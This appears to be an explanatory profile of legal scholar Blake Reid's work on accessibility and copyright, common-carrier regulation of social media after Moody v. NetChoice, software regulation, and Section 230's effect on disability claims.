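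That did not solve the problem, and in 1996 Congress passed the Chafee Amendment, which lets specialised non-profits and government agencies copy and distribute accessible books without permission or payment. Its sponsor, Senator John Chafee, said publishers did not want to refuse requests but treated them as "simply a low priority". Blind students were getting textbooks too late to use in class.

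This is Reid's best evidence, because readers waited months or years for consent that copyright owners had no particular wish to withhold. It doesn't show that publishers were hostile, and their trade association did not object in 1975 when disability groups asked for an exception to let radio services read books aloud. The association also helped negotiate the Chafee Amendment. But Reid's claim can be true even if most publishers were willing to help, because it is about whose interests the law put first.

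The second history, of film and television, went differently. Silent films had shown their dialogue on screen, but sound films did not, which shut deaf audiences out. Congress soon moved responsibility for captioned films from the Library of Congress to the federal education authorities, and Reid finds that copyright mostly stopped being an obstacle. Television captioning later came under the FCC. A 1990 law required most new television sets to display captions. The FCC then required distributors to provide captions and left them to settle the details with programme owners.

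The comparison supports Reid's argument that accessibility does not have to begin with a request for permission. But television, unlike book publishing, had a regulator and a manageable number of distributors. Copyright also remained an issue for video. Netflix argued in the Massachusetts case that adding captions to other companies' films could expose it to infringement claims, and Reid had to seek Section 1201 exemptions for captioning.

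Reid argues from the two histories that copyright exceptions should be seen as an "important-but-modest reversal" of copyright's intrusion, and that disability law should then decide who must make works accessible. He disagrees with scholars who expected more from the Marrakesh Treaty. Donald Harris wrote that the treaty "goes a long way" towards ending the shortage of accessible books, and Lea Shaver wrote that non-profits may serve neglected readers once copyright barriers are removed. Reid answers that removing those barriers does not fund accessible books or require anyone to produce them. He calls his own recommendations preliminary.

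### An e-book that a screen reader cannot read

In 1967 Anthony Oettinger, president of the Association for Computing Machinery, warned Congress that its copyright bill could make a blind man an infringer for using a machine to read his own book aloud. E-books later raised much the same problem, because a digital lock can stop a blind person's screen reader from reading the text of a novel they have bought.

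The ADA gives the reader little help against a bookseller, because the Justice Department's rules do not require booksellers to change their stock to include accessible versions. Title II of the ADA does require state and local bodies to make their services accessible, so a public library or state university may have to supply a version the reader can use.

Copyright then limits who may make that version. A qualifying non-profit or agency can rely on the Chafee Amendment. Reid mistakenly describes the original amendment as covering only non-fiction. It covered "nondramatic" literary works, a category that includes novels but not plays, and Congress removed that limit in 2018. An individual can rely on fair use. The House report on the 1976 Act gave making a single copy for a blind person as an example of fair use, and the Supreme Court repeated the example in 1984. *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust*,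 the 2014 decision on digitised library books that Reid cited in the classroom captioning dispute, applied fair use much more widely.

The reader still needs the e-book exemption from Section 1201 to break the lock. As Reid described it in 2021, one part covers copying under the Chafee Amendment, and another lets people with print disabilities unlock a book if the copyright owner has received its price. The reader qualifies because they paid for the novel.

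The reader may now listen to the book but still has to find software to remove the lock, and the publisher can put the same lock on its next novel. Copyright worries can also discourage companies from building in read-aloud features. When the National Federation of the Blind complained about the Kindle, Amazon cited the Authors Guild's copyright objections.

### The curb-cut argument

In *The Curb-Cut Effect and the Perils of Accessibility without Disability*, Reid (2024) objects to treating benefits for non-disabled people as the reason for accessibility, though he accepts that those benefits are real. Campaigners often defend accessibility by saying that it helps everyone. The standard example is the curb cut, a small ramp between pavement and road that was built for wheelchair users but also helps people with pushchairs and luggage.

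The argument has been useful in Congress. When it required caption decoders in 1990, it found that captions could also help children learn to read and immigrants learn English. Reid worries, following the disability and design scholars Liz Jackson and Alex Haagaard, that support won this way lasts only while disabled and non-disabled people want the same thing. Someone with a pushchair needs a reasonably smooth slope, but a wheelchair user also needs a level transition at the bottom, with no gap. Similarly, the FCC required captions years before it set any standard for their quality.

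Needs that few people share are the least likely to be met. Haagaard observes that institutions readily support ramps and captions, but are less willing to provide plain-language texts and least willing to offer flexible times. Reid gives the example of remote work. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, disabled employees often requested it and courts were often sceptical. When everyone needed it, employers adopted it, and commentators praised it as good for disabled workers, although deaf staff often had video meetings without captions or interpreters. Executives then began calling people back to the office.

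Reid's chapter in *Feminist Cyberlaw*, a peer-reviewed collection edited by Meg Leta Jones and Amanda Levendowski, also describes how disabled inventors lose credit. Betsey Farber, who had arthritis, conceived some of OXO's easy-grip kitchen tools, but the popular story was that her husband had kindly made them for her.

Elizabeth Emens, a legal scholar, has defended drawing attention to the benefits for non-disabled people. Reid grants that this matters in principle and in practice. But he replies that partial improvements can make further ones harder to win, because the remaining changes help only disabled people, so the original argument no longer supports them.

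The examples fit this account but do not prove it. Ordinary regulatory delay could explain just as well as the curb-cut argument why caption quality standards came late. Without the findings about literacy, Congress might not have required decoders at all. But Reid's advice does not depend on proving harm in each case. He wants advocates to argue from disabled people's civil and human rights, which apply even when nobody else benefits.

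He also warns that accessibility can become a by-product of work done for other people. In a recent example reported by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Jonathan Zong and Frank Elavsky observed that developers were adapting websites for AI systems to read, after long neglecting disabled users who had asked for similar changes. They called this "closer to the inverse" of the curb-cut effect. On Reid's reasoning, disabled users can count on such improvements only as long as they also serve AI systems.

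## What does he argue about regulating platforms and software, and what is his post today?

In 2023 Reid handed the clinic to Vivek Krishnamurthy and became an associate professor on Colorado Law's research faculty. Some online biographies still give his old title. He told Colorado Law that he would most miss supervising student attorneys every day. He kept his telecommunications course and began teaching copyright. His website also lists a seminar on digital civil rights and liberties.

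Reid is now faculty director of the Telecom and Platforms Initiative at the Silicon Flatirons Center, according to Colorado Law's directory. He, the law professor Jerry Kang and the privacy lawyer Alan Butler are co-authors of *Communications Law and Policy: Cases and Materials*, a casebook that is free to download.

In the 2023 interview, he said technology lawyers need curiosity more than deep technical expertise. They should be able to talk to the people who build and use a technology, and then act as a "translation layer" between them and policymakers.

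### Software in everything

Reid wrote one of his earlier articles on regulation, "Regulating Software When Everything Has Software", with Paul Ohm, one of the professors who had supervised the Halderman filing. It appeared in the George Washington Law Review in 2016. They described how government agencies were shifting from regulating physical things to regulating computer code. Agencies that once had little to do with each other were starting to write rules for the same software, and goals such as privacy, safety, environmental protection and copyright enforcement could conflict. Ohm and Reid expected agencies to fight over jurisdiction and make inconsistent rules. They considered the benefits of a new agency with some central authority over software.

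Such an agency might settle conflicts like the one over the clinic's 2015 security research exemption sooner. But it would need to understand brakes and pacemakers as well as code, and the existing agencies have that knowledge.

Reid has also written about regulating AI. In early 2024, when asked for a German soldier of 1943, Google's Gemini produced images that included an Asian woman and a Black man in Nazi uniforms. Grimmelmann, Reid and Rozenshtein (2024) begin *Generative Baseline Hell and the Regulation of Machine-Learning Foundation Models* with this episode. They argue that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind such products, have no neutral baseline. If they are right, a law against biased output has to specify what to compare the output with. The historical record, the training data and the present population would each give a different result.

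### Are social media companies common carriers?

Most of Reid's recent work on platforms concerns common carriage, a much older legal idea. A common carrier is a business that the law requires to serve everyone on non-discriminatory terms, as it has required of telephone companies. In 2021 Florida and Texas applied the idea to social media.

The Texas law barred large platforms from "censoring" users because of their viewpoint. The Florida law barred platforms from banning candidates for office, hiding posts by or about them, or acting against news organisations because of what they published. Both laws also required platforms to give users reasons for removing or altering their posts, according to the legal information site Justia's page on *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued under the First Amendment. The Eleventh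 Circuit kept most of the Florida law on hold, but the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law.

Both states drew on the work of law professors Adam Candeub and Eugene Volokh. Candeub compared the power of search engines and social media companies with that of Internet providers, and argued that regulating communications networks as common carriers had clear historical precedent. Volokh argued that the law could justifiably stop a few platforms from discriminating by viewpoint because they had become so influential and so willing to exclude material central to political debate. In his view, the First Amendment gives a platform no right to refuse to host other people's speech.

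Their arguments spread quickly. Justice Clarence Thomas cited Candeub repeatedly in a 2021 opinion, and a Texas legislator cited Thomas when opening debate on the state's bill. Texas then hired Candeub to write an expert report on the history of common carriage. The platforms objected that the report was just a "second legal brief" for the state, and the trial judge declined to rely on it.

In *Uncommon Carriage*, Reid (2024) argues that there is no general law of common carriage for judges to apply. The Stanford Law Review published the article while the cases were before the Supreme Court. He thinks the phrase conflates three questions that must be answered separately: which businesses are common carriers, what rules they have to follow, and what the First Amendment allows.

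To decide which businesses count, judges often look at a company's characteristics. Reid builds on work by Christopher Yoo, another telecommunications scholar, in examining the main tests:

- **Public interest.** A common carrier is supposed to be "affected with the public interest", but so is nearly every business.
- **Industry.** Common carriers have usually worked in transport or communications. But Congress deregulated airlines and trucking, and the law does not treat broadcasters as common carriers. Judge Andrew Oldham of the Fifth Circuit compared social media companies with Verizon and AT&T, although the Texas law exempts Internet providers.
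- **Holding out.** A common carrier offers its service to the whole public. Oldham thought platforms did this because everyone accepts the same terms of use. The Eleventh Circuit thought they did not, because those terms let them reject particular messages and users.
- **Market power.** A monopoly may be a good reason to impose a duty to serve everyone, but it does not identify existing common carriers. A few companies dominate the sale of sweets and eyeglasses without being common carriers, while transport companies with plenty of competitors have been.

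The holding-out test is also circular. A company that serves everyone is a common carrier and must not discriminate. If it starts to discriminate, it no longer serves everyone, so it is no longer a common carrier and the ban does not apply. Oldham tried to avoid this by saying that platforms could not escape a common carrier's obligations by violating them. Reid replies that this assumes platforms already had those obligations, which was the question.

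The same puzzle had come up over net neutrality. The FCC's 2015 rules covered Internet providers that offered access to all or substantially all of the Internet, so a provider that openly sold a heavily filtered service might not have been covered. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, objected that this reduced the rules to a "simple prohibition against false advertising".

In practice, legislatures have mostly decided which businesses are common carriers by naming particular industries. Congress covered railroads in 1887, oil pipelines in 1906, and telegraph and telephone companies in 1910. The Communications Act of 1934 expressly excluded radio broadcasters. The FCC made internet providers common carriers in 2015, reversed itself in 2017 and tried again in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck down the last attempt in January 2025.

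Florida and Texas also used the label in their statutes but wrote their own definitions. Florida's definition covers services with $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users. Reid sees no obvious legal effect in the label itself.

### What would a common carrier have to do?

Reid shows that common carriers' duties also varied, which makes uncertainty about the category matter more. An 1848 New York law required telegraph companies to send messages in the order they received them, but allowed newspapers to arrange priority for news. A federal law of 1888 required equal facilities for everyone. The statutes for railroads and telephones banned only "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination, so a telephone company could treat two customers differently if their services were not really alike or if it had a reasonable justification.

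Courts also disagreed about harmful messages. In 1940 one federal appeals court held that telegraph companies had a duty to transmit defamatory telegrams, while other courts held companies liable for knowingly transmitting them. Many courts let telephone companies cut off customers who used the line for illegal gambling. The 2015 net neutrality rules protected only lawful content and allowed "reasonable network management", which the FCC declined to define in detail.

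This history makes it hard to say what an ordinary common carrier's duties would be on a social media site. Bhagwat (2025), in *Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers*, takes them to mean hosting all legal content without discrimination and giving every user equal access. The Florida law is narrower, since much of it protects candidates and news organisations. Oldham nevertheless described the Texas law as ordinary common carrier obligations adapted to a new medium.

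Reid thinks the common carriage label appeals to lawmakers and judges because of the third question, about the First Amendment. Thomas's 2021 opinion compared platforms with telephones, railroads and toll bridges to suggest that courts should examine laws regulating platforms less strictly. It did not identify any existing set of rules that platforms had to follow. Reid calls common carriage an "attractive nuisance", the legal term for a hazard that draws in children, because it lets judges avoid the harder question of how far government should control a private company's choices about speech.

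He would have lawmakers identify a particular problem and the companies that cause it, then write a rule suited to both. Courts would ask whether that rule violates the First Amendment. This is slower than applying a label and leaves companies less sure in advance what the law allows. Reid would reply that the label never gave them much certainty.

In *What's in a Name?*, Yoo (2024) reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. He finds no support in the federal statutes for classifying social media as common carriers, and argues that a legislature's choice of label plays no significant role in the constitutional analysis. He had written earlier that a coherent definition of common carriage had "long proven elusive", but he still works through the traditional criteria. Reid goes further by questioning whether a single body of law underlies those criteria.

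Yoo and Reid also disagree about how easily a company can escape the holding-out test. Yoo thinks it only has to stop offering its service to everyone. Reid points out that an Internet provider that filtered heavily would anger its customers and might lose its protection from copyright claims. No provider had said publicly that it wanted to sell a heavily filtered service.

Reid's criticism is strongest against Oldham and the two legislatures, who relied on the "common carrier" label. It is weaker against Volokh, who wrote that he did not want to claim platforms were common carriers under existing law. Volokh's argument requires only that platforms be similar enough to common carriers for a comparable duty to be constitutional. Reid's evidence may even help Volokh, since it shows that legislatures have imposed many kinds of duty to carry speech and that courts have upheld some of them. Reid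 accepts that history cannot settle the political argument. His point applies equally to net neutrality, which he had supported on behalf of deaf and hard of hearing clients.

### The Supreme Court's answer

The Supreme Court decided the two cases together on 1 July 2024 as *Moody v. NetChoice*. It unanimously threw out both appeals court rulings and sent the cases back, as Reason reported. The trial courts' orders blocking the laws stayed in force, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *SCOTUS Moody Ruling a Win for Online Platforms* (2024).

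NetChoice had brought facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole. To win one under the First Amendment, a challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The lower courts had concentrated on Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds and had not worked out whether the laws also covered services such as direct messages, email filters or payments, or whether the First Amendment protected those too.

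Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless gave the lower courts guidance on feeds. In a clear rejection of the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, she wrote that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expression, and that a state cannot interfere with those choices merely to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. The majority did not decide whether platforms could be common carriers. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, criticised it for ignoring the states' argument, and Thomas again defended the comparison.

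The ruling fits Reid's approach better than it fits either side's use of the common carriage label. The Court wanted to know which services a law covered and what it required of each, much as he had recommended. But the ruling does not establish that common carriage law is incoherent, and a future court could still give the category some weight for services such as private messaging.

### Telecommunications law after Moody

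Reid (2026) returned to the decision in a UC Davis Law Review article, *Moody v. Netchoice and Telecom Law's First Amendment*. He argues that the decision belongs to a long line of telecommunications cases in which the quality of the lawmaking influenced the result.

Lawyers usually explain those cases by the technology involved, or by how strictly the Court examined each law. In *Red Lion v. FCC* (1969), the Court upheld FCC rules giving airtime to people a broadcaster had attacked. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, it struck down a Florida law giving political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers. The standard explanation is that broadcasters, unlike newspapers, use scarce public airwaves. In the *Turner* cases of the 1990s, the Court asked for more evidence about a law requiring cable systems to carry local television stations, then upheld it three years later.

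Reid thinks this explanation overlooks the institutions behind the rules. The FCC had technical expertise and developed detailed regulations over many years. Congress and the agency could also revise a rule after a court found fault with it. Florida's newspaper law, by contrast, was a single paragraph. On his account, the justices in *Moody*, a decision he calls "a cry for help", had to examine two broad state laws without the support that an expert agency had once given them.

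He puts part of the blame on the Court itself, because it weakened federal agencies and took more power for judges. Three days before *Moody*, it ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes. Reid sees the FCC and Congress being replaced by inexperienced state legislatures and appeals courts, especially the Fifth Circuit, that are often unwilling to follow the Court's guidance. He wants the Court to return power to federal agencies and rebuild its working relationship with Congress and the lower courts.

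*Turner* fits this theory well, because the Court sent the case back for better evidence. *Tornillo* is harder to explain this way. The Court said the Florida law would have failed even if it cost newspapers nothing, because it interfered with editors' choices. A more carefully drafted right of reply would have had the same defect. Relying on the FCC is also difficult in practice, because the agency reversed its position on net neutrality as control of it changed. Greater expertise might give courts better evidence without making the rules more stable.

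### Section 230 and disability

Congress had taken a different approach to online services in Section 230, part of a 1996 law. Section 230 keeps these services from being treated as the publisher of what other people post, and separately protects many of their decisions to remove material. An Internet forum can therefore usually leave a defamatory post up, or take a lawful one down, without being liable. Section 230 does not protect services from copyright or other intellectual property claims.

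Both sides of the common carrier dispute relied on Section 230. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned that because Congress protected platforms' freedom to choose among messages, it probably did not regard them as common carriers. Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington, then FCC commissioners, argued the opposite side in Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. They wrote that Section 230 distinguishes platforms from the people whose speech they host, which undermines the platforms' claim that hosting is their own expression. That argument is hard to sustain for curated feeds after *Moody*, because the majority treated the selection itself as expression.

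In *Race, Disability, and Section 230* (2024), Reid writes mainly about how Section 230 immunity affects civil rights law. He was responding to Spencer Overton and Catherine Powell, who had described how platforms used Section 230 to avoid laws against racial discrimination in housing, employment and credit. He thinks the immunity threatens disability law in the same way.

His example is two lawsuits the National Association of the Deaf brought against Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for failing to caption audio and video on their websites. Courts in Massachusetts, where the cases were heard, accept that the ADA can apply to a website, and the court found that the claims could ordinarily go ahead. But it held that Section 230 blocked them for third-party content. The parties then had to sort out which recordings belonged to the universities and which to students or individual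 professors.

Magistrate Judge Katherine Robertson called the association's plea for access "compelling" but found that existing case law did not allow a disability exception. The cases settled before an appeals court ruled on the point. Reid objects that nobody would have excused a university from disability law in the past merely because its students and teachers were involved, and that moving the same activity online should not change this.

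He is cautious about reform, however. Section 230 also protects platforms when they remove hate speech and disinformation, and a badly drafted change could discourage them from helping users make posts accessible. He warns civil rights groups against joining forces with politicians who want to compel platforms to carry such material. Removing the immunity would also achieve little where courts hold that the ADA does not apply to websites, because advocates could use up their political influence on Section 230 and still have no claim to bring.

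Reid's short article does not propose wording for an amendment. A later student article, Christian Rozolis's *Unmoderated Discrimination*, goes further. Rozolis, who thanks Reid for comments on the work, proposes removing platforms' automatic immunity where the content they host contributes to inaccessibility. Section 230 would then no longer automatically block a deaf user's claim over an uncaptioned video. The court would still have to decide how many user videos a platform can caption before the cost becomes an undue burden.
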